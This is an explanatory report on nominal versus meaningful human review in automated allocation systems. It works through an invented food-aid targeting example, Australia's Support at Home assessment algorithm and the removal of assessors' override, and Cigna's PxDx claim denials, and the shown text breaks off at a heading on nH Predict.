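# Governing automated allocation systems that rely on human reviewers

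## How automated allocation with human reviewers works

Automated allocation is the use of software to score or rank people, households or places so that an institution can distribute something scarce, such as food, cash, nursing care or new water pipes. Aid agencies, governments, insurers and utilities all do this, and many require a human reviewer to approve, change or reject the software's output before it takes effect. The full sequence, from data collection to appeal, is called the allocation pipeline.

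Reviewers differ greatly in how much they affect outcomes. One may notice that a form is wrong and save a family's rations. Another may sign several hundred results a day without the power to alter any of them. The second case is nominal review, which the institution records as done even though it could not, or did not, affect the outcome. Both reviewers leave a name and a time against each case, so an outsider cannot tell from the signatures alone which kind of review took place. Spatola (2026), in *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop*, warns that policymakers "may confuse human presence with human judgment".

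### One programme from intake to appeal

Take an invented programme. A drought has hit a district of 66,000 households, and an aid agency has food for 24,000 of them.

The agency begins with intake, when its staff ask village leaders to list every household. The resulting list has 60,000 households and misses another 6,000 that live past the end of the road, arrived last year, or are on bad terms with whoever drew it up. The World Food Programme (WFP), the United Nations' food-aid agency, warns in *Inclusive targeting and prioritization processes* that listing may omit marginalised groups, by oversight or on purpose, and so exclude them from every later step. Because the software builds the reviewers' queue from the list, the 6,000 missing households are excluded before anyone computes a score, and reviewers never see them.

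The next step is to score each household. Measuring what 60,000 households eat or spend would take months, so enumerators record traits they can see or ask about quickly, and a formula uses these traits to estimate poverty. This method is called a proxy means test, and at least fifty low- and middle-income countries use it, according to *On the Meta-Design of Allocation Problems* (2026). WFP also selects recipients by traits that predict vulnerability or that communities have validated. It reserves measured outcomes for monitoring and for choosing areas, as it explains in *Concerns Regarding the Use of Outcome Indicators During the Targeting Process* (2025).

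The invented agency's formula estimates monthly spending per person in dollars. It starts at 70, subtracts 10 for each member of the household, and adds 14 for a metal roof, 12 for a phone, and smaller amounts for livestock and tools. For a household of five with a metal roof and none of the other assets, the estimate is 70 − 50 + 14 = 34. This family actually lives on 15 dollars per person, and a shelter charity gave them the roof after a flood. The formula adds 14 for the roof anyway, because somebody decided, perhaps years earlier, to count all metal roofs as a sign of wealth, and nobody at the agency made that judgment about this family in particular.

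The software takes seconds to sort the 60,000 estimates from lowest to highest and draw a line under the 24,000th. The stock in the warehouse determines where the line falls. If a donor pulls out, the line moves up, and some people fall below it even though their circumstances have not changed. In WFP's terms, set out in *Targeting and Prioritization*, *targeting* means selecting people for assistance, and *prioritization* means choosing those in greater need among them when resources fall short.

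In *The Paradox of Prioritization in Public Sector Algorithms*, Moon and Guha (2026) express the rule as a probability. People fall into ranked categories, and the agency serves everyone in one category before moving to the next. Everyone in a category that the budget fully covers has a probability of 1. In the category where the budget runs out, each person's chance is the budget minus the number of people ranked higher, divided by the size of the category. Everyone in a lower category has a chance of 0. If the agency sorted its list into four bands of 15,000 households, its 24,000 rations would give each household in the second band a chance of (24,000 − 15,000) / 15,000 = 0.6. If the supply fell to 18,000 rations, that chance would fall to 0.2, while every first-band household would still be served. First-band households would go from being 1.7 times as likely to receive a ration as second-band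 households to five times as likely. Moon and Guha show that relative gaps between social groups can grow without limit as resources shrink, even when nobody discriminates within a category. Reserving a share of the budget for each category gives everyone some chance, but it means serving some people ahead of others in greater need.

People first see the cases at this stage, when twenty reviewers have five working days to check all 60,000. For each case, the screen shows a name, an estimate, a rank and a suggested answer, with buttons to accept or change the answer. It has a field for the roof, but no field for who paid for the roof.

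On the fifth evening, the agency releases the list to the partners who hand out the food. Any case that nobody has opened keeps the software's answer, because whoever configured the system chose that default. After release, eligible people of low standing may come under pressure to give up their registration tokens, as WFP notes. The World Bank's handbook *Revisiting Targeting in Social Assistance* (2022) stresses that targeting can fail at any step of the delivery chain.

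Appeal is the last stage. It helps the 6,000 unlisted households least, although the pipeline failed them first, because they have received no refusal to contest. A listed household can complain by phone or in person, but by the time a panel agrees with it, the agency has handed out all 24,000 rations. The agency must then add the family to the next round or take a ration back from someone else.

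### Counting the mistakes

Two rates measure how far a list misses the people it is meant for. Exclusion error is the number of eligible people the system leaves out, divided by all eligible people. Inclusion error is the number of ineligible people it selects, divided by everyone it selects. *Enhancing Poverty Targeting with Spatial Machine Learning* (2025) gives these standard formulas, whose different denominators are easy to overlook.

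A smaller version of the programme has ten households and four rations. A household is eligible if it actually spends less than 30 dollars per person. Household B is the family with the donated roof.

| Household | Actual spending | Estimated spending | Rank | Eligible | Selected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 12 | 18 | 1 | yes | yes |
| B | 15 | 34 | 6 | yes | no |
| C | 19 | 22 | 2 | yes | yes |
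| D | 22 | 29 | 4 | yes | yes |
| E | 26 | 38 | 7 | yes | no |
| F | 33 | 25 | 3 | no | yes |
| G | 37 | 31 | 5 | no | no |
| H | 45 | 44 | 8 | no | no |
| I | 60 | 52 | 9 | no | no |
| J | 80 | 71 | 10 | no | no |

Five households are eligible and two of them, B and E, get nothing, so exclusion error is 2/5, or 40 per cent. Four households get food and one, F, does not qualify, so inclusion error is 1/4, or 25 per cent. A fifth ration would go to G, which does not qualify either, and both rates would then be 40 per cent. *A hybrid approach to targeting social assistance* (2022) points out that the two rates are always equal when the number of households selected equals the number eligible.

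Error rates depend on the budget as well as on the formula. *AllotNet* (2026) tests one ranking on household data from Kismayo in Somalia. With places for 15 per cent of households, the ranking misses 62 per cent of those in the worst food-security phases, and 19 per cent of its selections fall outside that group. With the same ranking and as many places as there are households in that group, both error rates are 35 per cent.

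If a reviewer now learns about the roof and corrects B's estimate to 20, B moves up to second place. There are still only four rations, so D, which is also eligible but in the last funded place, drops out. F keeps its ration. The correction does some good, since B is poorer than D, but both error rates stay the same. To improve them, the reviewer would have had to find F. *Revisiting Targeting in Social Assistance* makes the general point that under a fixed budget, every non-poor person on the list uses up money that could have reached a poor one, so cutting inclusion errors is a way to cut exclusion errors.

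The error rate also depends on how exclusion is defined. WFP's *Methodological Note on Targeting Errors Measurement* (2025) treats vulnerable households that an agency leaves out for lack of funds as "excluded by design" and omits them from the error calculation. In the small example, the agency could feed only four of the five eligible households, so E, the least poor of the five, counts as excluded by design. B is then the only error among the remaining four, and exclusion error falls from 40 per cent to 25 per cent, although the allocation hasn't changed. WFP uses this definition to judge the targeting method separately from the funding, and it asks offices to report the households excluded by design as well. A board that receives only the error rate will not know that E was left out.

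The choice of benchmark matters at least as much. In a ten-person example in the World Bank's *Measuring the Performance of Targeting Methods*, a programme that pays only the third- and fourth-poorest people has an inclusion error of zero when measured against the poverty line and 100 per cent when measured against the poorest fifth. Published figures are therefore hard to compare. *Poverty Targeting with Imperfect Information* (2025) reports average errors for basic proxy means tests in nine African countries of about 37 per cent for inclusion and 72 per cent for exclusion. WFP gives 5 to 20 per cent as the usual range for errors in its targeting designs. It also tells offices never to tolerate 50 per cent because this would equal random selection, but that is true only where half the population is in need. In the Burkina Faso data used in *A hybrid approach to targeting social assistance*,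 random selection would have produced errors of 80 per cent.

### What a reviewer needs

To save B's ration, a reviewer would have needed several things at once. In *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) name four conditions: causal power (the ability to make a relevant change), epistemic access (sufficient knowledge of the situation), self-control (which includes the ability to stay focused on the task), and fitting intentions (wanting to do the job properly). In an allocation office, this means reviewers need authority, information, time, competence, and freedom to disagree without penalty.

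Reviewers have authority when the changes they make last. Sterz and colleagues call a control that only seems to work a "pseudo-option". A "change" button whose effect disappears at the next overnight recalculation would be one. Lacking a real choice also seems to affect how reviewers see their own role. In an experiment about a drone crash, *Don't blame me* (2026) found that overseers without a meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable and saw a weaker causal link between themselves and the crash.

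The information reviewers receive has to include what the score leaves out, which in this case is where the roof came from. It should also cover how an override (a decision that differs from the software's output) will affect other people, since D lost its food because of a correction to somebody else's file. Sterz and colleagues treat competence as what makes a person likely to gain the necessary knowledge and use it, rather than as a separate condition. In practice, an agency has to train reviewers for it, preferably with examples of the software's failures.

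Reviewers' freedom to override the system without penalty is easy to overlook, because the rules may give them full authority while their workplace takes it away. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees how EU institutions handle personal data, gives an example from Poland in *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025). Between 2014 and 2019, Poland's employment service used an algorithm to sort job seekers into three categories that determined how much support they got. Advisers could override the algorithm, but they had heavy workloads, little training and no clear guidance on when to step in, and some local managers discouraged or forbade overrides for fear of scrutiny from above.

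Even a sensible record-keeping rule can discourage reviewers from overriding the system. Sterz and colleagues suggest that reviewers who must file a report after each override may let a bad output stand if they doubt they can explain their decision. The agency can hardly do without the reports, since outsiders need them to reconstruct what happened. But if reviewers must give written reasons only when they disagree with the system, agreeing is always less work.

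### Time, and who gets any of it

Time is the easiest condition to check. The time available for each case is the reviewers' total working time divided by the number of cases. In the invented programme, twenty reviewers each work 360 minutes a day, or 7,200 minutes in total. They receive 12,000 cases a day, which leaves 36 seconds for each.

That is an upper limit, because it leaves no time for slow pages or questions to a colleague. The time limit also caps the override rate, the share of reviewed cases in which the reviewer departs from the software. Each reviewer has 600 cases a day. If accepting a case takes 20 seconds and overriding one takes ten minutes, with a phone call and a written reason, the reviewer can override at most 16 a day. That is under 3 per cent of the queue, even if the software is wrong about 30 per cent of households. The agency would need 334 reviewers to give every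 case ten minutes.

Haste worsens automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output even when other evidence shows that it is wrong. Sterz and colleagues observe that this bias is especially likely when a system performs well, since it is then rational for reviewers to focus on other things. If the software is right 97% of the time, a reviewer who accepts everything will be too, and may do so for weeks without consequences. The score also leads reviewers to give more weight to evidence that supports it and less to evidence against it. Expertise gives only partial protection. The EDPS describes an experiment from the journal *Radiology* in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions from an AI system. Their accuracy fell significantly when the suggestion was wrong, regardless of their experience.

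One remedy is to have reviewers record their own judgement before they see the software's, but this takes more time than the 36 seconds allow. Reviewers can also trust the software too little. *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (2026) describes algorithm aversion, in which people who have seen an algorithm make a mistake discount its advice even though it still does better than the human alternative. So an override rate, high or low, does not by itself show that review is working.

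An agency short of reviewers can also send them fewer cases. If it sends only the 24,000 households that the software selected, reviewers get 4,800 cases a day and have 90 seconds for each, but they can only take food away. In the small example, they might catch F, but its ration would pass to the next in rank, G, which does not qualify either. They would never see B, because the software did not select it. If the agency instead sends the 3,000 households on each side of the cutoff, reviewers have six minutes a case but do not see the formula's worst mistakes, such as the destitute family at rank 50,000.

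Some preselection of cases for human review is reasonable. Sterz and colleagues list it among the things that can help, because a reviewer with fewer cases can know more about each. But no human reviews the cases that the filter passes over. Binns and Veale (2021), in *Is That Your Final Decision?*, point out that a process in several stages can fully automate the decision for some people even where human review is adequate in general. Whoever writes the routing rule can therefore determine thousands of outcomes without considering any individual case. WFP advises its offices to include households judged ineligible in spot checks, because the process may have misclassified them.

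### Why institutions add reviewers anyway

Institutions have several reasons for adding human review, even though it can easily become a formality. The law requires some of them to provide meaningful human involvement, which means review by someone with the competence, information, time and authority to change the result. Others hope a reviewer will catch unusual cases. Many want the process to look legitimate to the people it refuses, or want someone to answer for errors. *Humans in the Loop* (Crootof, Kaminski and Price, 2023) sorts such purposes into roles. A person may be there to correct errors, justify decisions, protect the dignity of the people affected, slow the system down, bear responsibility, merely show that the institution has done something, or preserve a job (the "warm body" role).

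These purposes conflict. The agency bought software to make allocation fast and uniform, but careful review of unusual cases makes it slower and less uniform. Holding reviewers responsible for errors can also make them a weaker check on the software. *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making* (2025) notes that people may follow the computer's advice to reduce their own responsibility. A reviewer who wrongly overrides the software bears the blame alone, while one who wrongly agrees with it can share the blame. An institution that mainly wants someone to blame also has little reason to give that person any power. *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (2025) argues that such arrangements often fail for reasons outside the human's control, and that lawmakers should assign responsibility accordingly instead of making the human a scapegoat.

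Crootof and colleagues conclude that regulators should decide what role the human should play, then regulate the human and machine together as one system. For the food-aid agency, that means regulating the list, the formula, the routing rule and the number of reviewers.

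## Australia's aged-care assessment tool: reviewers who could not change the result

Since 1 November 2025, an algorithm has determined how much government-funded help at home each newly assessed older Australian can get. A human assessor interviews the person and fills in the form, so the assessor knows far more about the case than the reviewers in the invented food-aid programme, who had a score and 36 seconds. But assessors have no authority to replace a result they think is wrong.

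The Support at Home programme has eight funding levels, worth 10,731 to 78,106 Australian dollars a year. A person assessed one level too low loses between 5,300 and 20,000 dollars a year, according to the Hindustan Times article *Australia’s aged care algorithm is under fire. At last, someone’s listening*.

### From the interview to a funding level

Assessors record information about a person's mobility, cognition, daily living and wider circumstances in a structured digital questionnaire, the Integrated Assessment Tool (IAT). The tool converts the answers into scores and then applies rules to sort people, as Open Forum's *How computers decide who gets care* explains. The questionnaire contains eleven clinically validated instruments, which assessors use when a case calls for them. According to the Department of Health, Disability and Ageing's *Assessor Portal User Guide 6* (2026), non-clinical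 assessors complete home-support assessments and clinical assessors complete comprehensive ones.

Two algorithms then process the assessment. The first algorithm sets the funding level in three layers, according to internal documents from the Department of Health, Disability and Ageing released under freedom-of-information law. The first layer measures what the person can and cannot do, and the second measures how much of the necessary help they already have. The third adjusts for compounding factors, which are complications that make one person's case harder than those of others with the same abilities and help.

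The first layer treats two hypothetical applicants alike if both need help to shower. The second layer separates them if one lives with a daughter who helps every morning and the other lives alone. The third layer may move the applicant who lives alone again if she also has a further complication, such as frequent falls.

The criteria for each level are in section 81-10 of the Aged Care Rules 2025, the regulations under Australia's new Aged Care Act. An official wrote in October 2025 that the Rules set out the first two layers but omit the third, which consists of regression equations. A regression equation gives each factor a weight, which analysts usually estimate from past cases. A family with a copy of the Rules could therefore follow only part of the calculation. HelloCare (2025) reports that the department insists the tool is a rule-based process and not artificial intelligence. The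 department may well be right, but assessors cannot depart from the rule in either case.

The second algorithm puts the person in a priority category, which affects how long they wait. According to SocialMag's *Aide à domicile* (2026), one family complained that their mother, who has a progressive neurological disease, faced a wait of ten to eleven months despite her considerable needs.

The assessment delegate, an official with delegated powers, then issues the formal decision. At least two people can therefore work on a case, but neither may change the level. Assessors still prepare the support plan and approve some services, within limits set by the algorithm's result. At a Senate hearing, Senator David Pocock asked the department what the assessors were for. According to The Medical Republic's *What are human assessors good for*, the answer was that they are there to run the algorithm.

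### How the override disappeared

The Department of Health and Aged Care tried out the questionnaire in 2023. Over three months, 22 assessment organisations that had volunteered completed 22,002 assessments, 10 per cent more than the target, according to the department's *Integrated Assessment Tool (IAT) Live Trial Final Report* (2024). But they fell short of the targets for First Nations people, people from culturally and linguistically diverse backgrounds, and assessments in hospital.

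The department wanted the trial data to develop a classification system, so the trial could not have tested the finished one. This explains how the department can cite 22,000 trial assessments even though Aged Care Guide, a website for families looking for care, reports an admission at a Senate hearing that nobody had trialled the algorithm before launch.

Taylor Fry, a consulting firm, reviewed the trial data for the department. Its reviewers did not examine the modelling. They mainly assessed whether the data suited a system that would run alongside funding assessments, and they treated the possibility of a human making the final funding decision as an important consideration. They wrote that it was "out of scope" to judge whether the system would perform well enough to remove that human. They called it prudent to run such a system for a period with no direct effect on funding, and they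 urged the department to validate the data further before acting on their advice. The department therefore cannot use the review as evidence that the algorithm was ready to work without an override, although these limits do not suggest that the algorithm is wrong.

The Medical Republic reported that the Senate hearing was told the decision to remove the override dated from the lead-up to the 2024–25 budget. Assessors were told otherwise for at least another year. HelloCare found that the department's May 2025 workforce guide still said they could accept or adjust the tool's results, and that the software had override buttons.

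The instruction to assessors changed just before Support at Home began on 1 November 2025. In mid-October, officials at the Department of Health, Disability and Ageing drafted a message for release on 31 October. It told assessors not to use the override "to alter an individual's ongoing home support classification", for example from level 3 to level 4. Assessors could still override the tool to recommend residential care or certain short-term services, such as end-of-life care. The talking points for calls to assessment organisations said more bluntly that if the tool recommended an ongoing level 5, the assessor would accept it.

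The override function stayed in the software and still prompted users for a reason. By then it resembled what Sterz and colleagues call a pseudo-option, except that the button worked but there was no legal authority for using it. Officials planned to monitor its use from 1 November and raise any use outside the guidance with the assessment organisations through contract management. They would take a "supportive and educational approach" at first. The contracts are worth 1.5 billion dollars over five years, according to the Australian National Audit Office's *Aged Care Single Assessment System*, so the organisations had good reason to comply.

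An override rate near zero after November 2025 would show that assessors were following an instruction, whether or not they agreed with the algorithm.

Officials also prepared a response saying that assessors could not override the result for First Nations people, but should use culturally appropriate instruments where suitable. One such instrument, the Kimberley Indigenous Cognitive Assessment, was used very little in the first half of the 2023 trial, which also recruited too few First Nations people. Later data may have filled the gap. The department says that more than 200,000 assessments from 2024–25 informed changes to the algorithm, as EconoTimes' *Commonwealth Ombudsman Urges Human Override for Aged-Care Decisions* (2026) reports.

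### Counting the requests for review

Older people who disagree with their level, or their registered supporters, have 28 days to ask the department in writing to reconsider. Assessors have no equivalent right. The answer officials prepared for cases where "the client, assessor or delegate" disagrees with the result lists only one remedy, a request from the client's side. A delegate can ask for a correction within 42 days, but only if someone made an error in the assessment, so this option is not available when an assessor entered every answer correctly and still thinks the level is too low.

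*Aged care assessments from humans not AI*, on the website of opposition politician David Batt, reports that officials told the Senate the department had received 989 review requests in the first five months, compared with 170 in all of 2024–25. That is about 198 a month, up from 14. The increase is a serious warning, but it does not show how much worse the decisions had become. The law and the programme changed on the same day, and people may have complained more because they heard others were complaining.

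Aged Care Guide gives outcomes for 541 requests. The department affirmed 92 decisions and varied or set aside 132. Applicants withdrew 215 requests, and the remaining 102 had no legal standing. These figures are second-hand, so readers should check them against the department's own record before relying on them.

The 132 changed decisions are 59 per cent of the 224 requests that ended in a decision on the merits, 24 per cent of the 541 outcomes, and 13 per cent of the 989 requests, if both sets of figures cover the same period. None of these percentages is the algorithm's error rate, meaning the share of older people it put at the wrong level.

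The people who ask for a review are not a random sample. Somebody whose level is too high has no reason to complain, and somebody with dementia and no family may be unable to. Applicants often do not know the reasoning behind their score, as Hindustan Times points out, so they may not realise that it is wrong. For these reasons, the number of requests would understate the number of errors. But people who feel sure of their case are more likely to apply, which would make the success rate among applicants higher than the error rate among everyone else.

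The outcomes are also hard to interpret. The department may vary a decision because the assessor recorded something wrongly or because the person's health has since declined, and in neither case did the algorithm fail. An affirmed decision may still be clinically wrong. If the official who reconsiders it must apply the same Rules, a level that follows from them will stand, however badly it fits the person. The 215 withdrawals may include cases where the applicant accepted an explanation, gave up or died.

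To estimate an error rate, the department would have to draw a random sample from all assessments, including uncontested ones, and have qualified clinicians judge each person's needs without seeing the algorithm's result. Some of the cases where a clinician chose a different level from the algorithm would reflect disagreement among clinicians, so two clinicians would need to judge at least part of the sample separately to measure that disagreement.

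### The Ombudsman's findings

Complaints had reached Parliament by February 2026, when the independent MP Monique Ryan asked the minister whether the reforms were "just 'robo aged care'" (Egan, 2026, *Aged Care Minister responds to concerns over Integrated Assessment Tool algorithm*). In April the Commonwealth Ombudsman, Iain Anderson, who investigates complaints about federal administration, opened a formal investigation. In *Commissioners welcome Ombudsman probe of automated aged care assessments* (2026), the Australian Human Rights Commission called human oversight, transparency and review essential to protecting older people.

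Anderson published his report on 26 October 2026. He concluded that the department had administered the assessment system unreasonably, and he made ten recommendations. He agreed with the department that assessors had no legal authority to replace the algorithm's decisions, but he was scathing about how this had come about. According to Orange City Life's *Watchdog urges human touch to veto aged care decisions*, he said the department had not understood important parts of the legal framework it had set up, and might still not understand them.

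That criticism bears on why assessors learned so late that they had lost the override. Officials may have held back an unpopular decision until the last moment, or they may have realised only in October 2025 that the Rules did not let delegates depart from the algorithm. The talking points from that month refer to "clear legal guidance", but the department withheld parts of the surrounding emails as legally privileged, so the released documents do not establish which explanation is correct. Anderson's remark fits the second better.

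He found that the public information did not adequately explain how an assessor's answers produce a result, and that the department had not complied with two of the Robodebt Royal Commission's recommendations on automated decisions. He called the tool a "technological black box". A year earlier, a department official had written that outside experts could scrutinise the algorithm because "it is not a black box model". Both descriptions can be true, because rules and regression equations are easier to inspect than many kinds of software, but only for people who have them. The department published information about the classification algorithm on 6 October 2026, about eleven months after launch. Anderson welcomed this but said it was not yet clear whether outside experts could use it to reproduce a result, EconoTimes reports.

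He also looked at the assessors who supply the algorithm's data. The department had not verified that all of them held the required clinical qualifications, and it had not enforced the quality controls in its contracts, according to UA.News' *Australian ombudsman calls elderly care assessment algorithm unfair*. SocialMag reports that the department also made too little use of complaints to detect faults. It had taken away the assessors' power to correct a bad result while neglecting two other ways of finding one.

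The department defended itself by citing the 2023 trial and its consultations. Anderson answered that both had dealt with older versions of the tool, under the previous law.

The investigation did not test the algorithm's clinical accuracy or estimate how often people received a wrong result. According to Orange City Life, Anderson said that many of the outcomes people had questioned were inappropriate, but those cases reached him through complaints and have the same limits as the review requests. His findings are strong evidence about how the department ran the system, but they don't establish the algorithm's error rate, which is presumably why he recommended an independent clinical evaluation.

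### Consistency against discretion

The department's main argument for binding assessors to the tool's result is fairness between applicants. It says that money for aged care is limited and that a standard method allocates support consistently, so that people with similar needs receive the same funding. This concern is reasonable. The Council of Elders (2026), which advises the government on aged care, noted that equity problems had been prevalent under the previous arrangements. If assessors could change levels freely, a person's funding might depend on which assessor they had or how forcefully their family argued.

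Giving assessors discretion also costs money. On 30 June 2026, more than 390,000 people had ongoing packages and over 106,000 were waiting for their approved level of help, according to HeadTopics' *Senate Report Calls for Human Override of Support at Home Algorithms*. If assessors raised one in ten of the 390,000 by a single level, at 5,300 to 20,000 dollars each, the extra cost would be 207 million to 780 million dollars a year. Unless the government added that money, it would have to come from other people's care, much as household D lost its ration when a reviewer corrected the estimate for household B.

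Critics dispute how fixed the budget is. The MP Rebekha Sharkie told Parliament that the government had underspent by $1.4 billion in the last financial year, and cited figures from the industry body Ageing Australia that providers could have served 30,000 more people. The minister, Sam Rae, blamed the underspending on providers' limited capacity. If he is right, care is limited by a shortage of workers rather than money, and overriding the tool to give one person more care would still take hours of help from someone else. If Ageing Australia is right, the budget argument for binding assessors to the tool's result is much weaker.

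A more basic objection is that the algorithm cannot deliver the consistency the department claims for it. It gives the same level for the same answers, but two assessors may record different answers for the same person. The Council of Elders reported in February 2026 that inconsistent training was leading to differing assessments. Every instrument in the questionnaire also has an error rate. If an assessor used all eleven instruments and each was independently right 95 per cent of the time, all eleven would be right in only 57 per cent of assessments (0.95¹¹). Few assessments use all eleven, and many single errors would leave the level unchanged, but near the boundary between two levels one answer could be worth thousands of dollars a year.

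Preventing assessors from changing the result may even make their discretion harder to see. An assessor who cannot raise a client's level can still describe the client's mobility a little more pessimistically. The record would then show a completed questionnaire and an accepted result, with no override to count or question.

A consistent tool is not necessarily accurate. Ideally, designers would assess many people, record the care they then received, and check whether it led to good outcomes. According to Hindustan Times, there is no public evidence that anyone did this. Instead, experts used people's answers to estimate how much support they would need, and the resulting funding may be systematically lower than experts would themselves recommend. If so, the algorithm applies the same underestimate to everyone.

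Whether overrides are the right remedy depends on which kind of error is most common. If the formula gives too little weight to dementia, the department should change the weight, because overrides would help only clients whose assessors noticed the problem and were willing to act. If the errors come from unusual combinations of circumstances that no questionnaire anticipates, changing the weights will not help, and a person has to judge each case. Nobody has published the evidence needed to say which kind is more common. Recorded overrides would have supplied some of it, because a cluster of overrides made for similar reasons would point to a fault in the formula. When the department told assessors to stop overriding results, it lost this evidence as well as the corrections.

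The finding on qualifications complicates the case for discretion. Clinical judgement is a good reason to trust an assessor over a formula only if the assessor has clinical training, and the department had not checked that all the assessors who needed this training had it. Restoring the override without first checking their training could give it to some assessors who are not competent to use it.

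### Escalation, override and the Senate

The government has so far preferred to let assessors refer results they believe are wrong to the department, under an escalation process it proposed in mid-2026. HelloCare (2026) called this "a modest administrative fix", and Anderson doubted that it was enough. On 16 October, ten days before his report came out, the government announced a new route for reviewing certain decisions. It expects a review route for exceptional circumstances to begin in January 2027.

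Anderson recommended a broader approach, with legislation that would let assessment delegates substitute their own decision when a result is clinically inappropriate or not in the older person's best interests. The department only "noted" this recommendation. The two approaches would treat many cases differently. An 84-year-old with arthritis and early memory loss is not exceptional in an aged-care system, yet the tool may still assign her a clinically inappropriate level. She might not qualify for a review limited to exceptional circumstances, while a delegate with Anderson's proposed power could correct the level before she received it. Central review would let a small team apply one standard across the country, but the team would need enough staff to handle the caseload. If assessors escalated only 1 per cent of 200,000 assessments a year, it would receive 2,000 cases.

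Senator Anne Ruston, the opposition's health and aged-care spokeswoman, introduced the Aged Care Amendment (Restoring Human Override for Aged Care Needs Assessments) Bill 2026. A petition, *End algorithm-only aged care assessments. Let a qualified human decide*, claims that the Senate has passed the bill and that the government is blocking it in the House of Representatives. This is a campaigner's account and would need to be confirmed in the parliamentary record.

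In an interim report in late November 2026, a Senate committee also recommended changing the law immediately to let clinicians override the algorithms at the point of assessment, one of 19 recommendations, according to HeadTopics and Cedar News' *Report finds Support at Home co-payments should be reviewed* (2026). Senators argued that the algorithms often underestimate need. The committee's chair, Penny Allman-Payne of the Greens, said the system was rationing care, and Ruston said the committee had vindicated the opposition's view that an algorithm should never have the final say. Their agreement carries some weight because their parties are far apart politically, but both oppose the government, and the committee had no more data on the algorithm's accuracy than Anderson did.

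An independent review of the classification and priority mechanisms may provide such data. The government has promised to publish the review and table it in Parliament in the first half of 2027. On the present timetable, the department will probably start deciding which cases count as exceptional before the review reports.

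## US health-coverage denials: reviewers with seconds per case

Doctors at Cigna, one of the largest US health insurers, had the formal authority to approve payments that the software proposed to refuse, but they spent about a second on each case and did not open the patient's file. Australia's aged-care assessors, by contrast, knew each applicant but could not change the result.

This report covers insurance claims alongside food aid and home care because insurers also divide limited funds, whether from premiums or an employer's health budget. Insurance claims also provide the best-documented example of reviewers signing off allocation decisions in bulk, because Cigna counted the cases each doctor cleared and reporters obtained the spreadsheets.

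### How Cigna's PxDx process works

Cigna's PxDx system, short for "procedure to diagnosis", checks bills for treatment that patients have already had. Cigna lists tests and procedures, with the diagnoses it accepts as reasons to pay for each. The software compares the procedure and diagnosis codes on the doctor's bill with this list. If they match, Cigna pays without human review. If they don't, the claim joins a batch of proposed refusals for a medical director, a doctor Cigna employs to review claims. The director signs the batch electronically, and Cigna refuses payment on the ground that the treatment was not medically necessary.

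ProPublica and The Capitol Forum revealed Cigna's process in 2023, using internal documents and interviews with former employees. Over two months of 2022, Cigna's doctors refused more than 300,000 claims this way, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each, or about 100 hours in total. A former Cigna doctor described signing 50 refusals in ten seconds. One medical director refused 121,000 claims in two months, another more than 80,000 and a third more than 63,000. If these figures all cover the same two months, three people signed most of the refusals.

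Many states require a doctor to review a claim before an insurer refuses it on medical grounds, so Cigna needed doctors' signatures on its denials. A former executive who helped conceive the system told reporters that his team thought it might fall into a legal grey zone, but that Cigna's lawyers approved it.

Cigna reviewed claims so quickly to save money. Former executives said that refusing a claim after the ordinary review by a nurse and then a doctor could cost a few hundred dollars, so Cigna had found it cheaper to pay many small bills without question. In 2014 it considered adding a test for nerve damage to the list, and it went on to do so. Its officials estimated that the change would produce more than 17,800 refusals a year and save about $2.4 million, or roughly $135 per refusal. If an ordinary review cost even $200, reviewing all of those claims would have cost about $3.6 million,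 so the change would save money only if the doctors did not review the claims properly.

### Cigna's reply

Cigna calls the press coverage a gross mischaracterisation. It says PxDx covers only about 50 low-cost procedures, that 94 per cent of the claims are paid automatically, and that nobody goes without care, because the review comes after treatment. A doctor who used the wrong code can resubmit the claim with a different one. Patients treated within Cigna's network should not receive a bill for a refused claim, and any savings go to the employers and other clients whose plans Cigna runs.

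Some of this correction is fair. Refusing to pay for a vitamin D test does much less harm than refusing an operation, and resubmitting a claim easily fixes a coding mistake. But the 94 per cent figure covers claims that never reached a doctor, so it doesn't change the 1.2 seconds that doctors spent on each claim they signed. If the 300,000 refusals were the other 6 per cent, the software handled about five million claims in those two months.

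Resubmitting a claim also fails when the code was right but the rule did not fit the patient. Nick van Terheyden, a doctor, had bone pain, and his physician ordered a $350 blood test that confirmed a vitamin D deficiency. Cigna refused to pay. When he appealed, a second Cigna doctor upheld the refusal because his records showed no earlier deficiency, although he could hardly have documented one without a test. Seven months after the test, an independent reviewer found that it had been medically necessary.

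Cigna says its medical directors have no incentive to deny claims. ProPublica reports that they received monthly scorecards showing how many PxDx cases they had cleared. Even without a bonus for refusals, a doctor under pressure to work quickly has a reason to sign the batch, because agreeing with the software is quicker.

### The Cigna litigation

Patients sued Cigna in California in 2023. Their plans promised that a medical director would decide whether care was medically necessary, and Cigna argued that it had kept this promise because its doctors used the PxDx algorithm to decide. Judge Dale Drozd of the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California rejected this argument in *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* (2025). He held that Cigna could not reasonably read the plan as letting an algorithm decide "so long as a medical director pushes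 the button". He added that doctors who spend 1.2 seconds on a request cannot even oversee the algorithm.

This is a useful legal statement of the difference between real and nominal review, but Drozd has not found that Cigna's doctors worked that way. At that stage of a case, a judge assumes the plaintiffs' factual allegations are true and asks whether they would amount to a breach. Courthouse News' *Judge advances case over Cigna use of algorithms to deny health claims* (2025) reports that Drozd let claims for breach of fiduciary duty and unfair competition go forward for some of the plaintiffs.

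Three of the six plaintiffs, including Suzanne Kisting-Leung, for whom the case is named, could not pursue those claims because PxDx had not handled their bills. A Cigna medical officer stated that every PxDx denial generates a separate letter and that no such letters existed for these three. The plaintiffs had no evidence to the contrary. A simple record for each case therefore settled which process Cigna had used, although it could not show how long a doctor thought about the claim.

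In its formal answer, Cigna (2025) denied that PxDx is an "algorithm". According to the *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026), Cigna has since handed over nearly 2.1 million pages of documents, and the case shares witnesses with a parallel one in Connecticut. The two sides proposed a deadline of 29 October 2026 for the plaintiffs to ask the court to certify a class. The existing timetable sets the trial for 30 November 2027.

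### nH Predict and the length of a nursing-home stay

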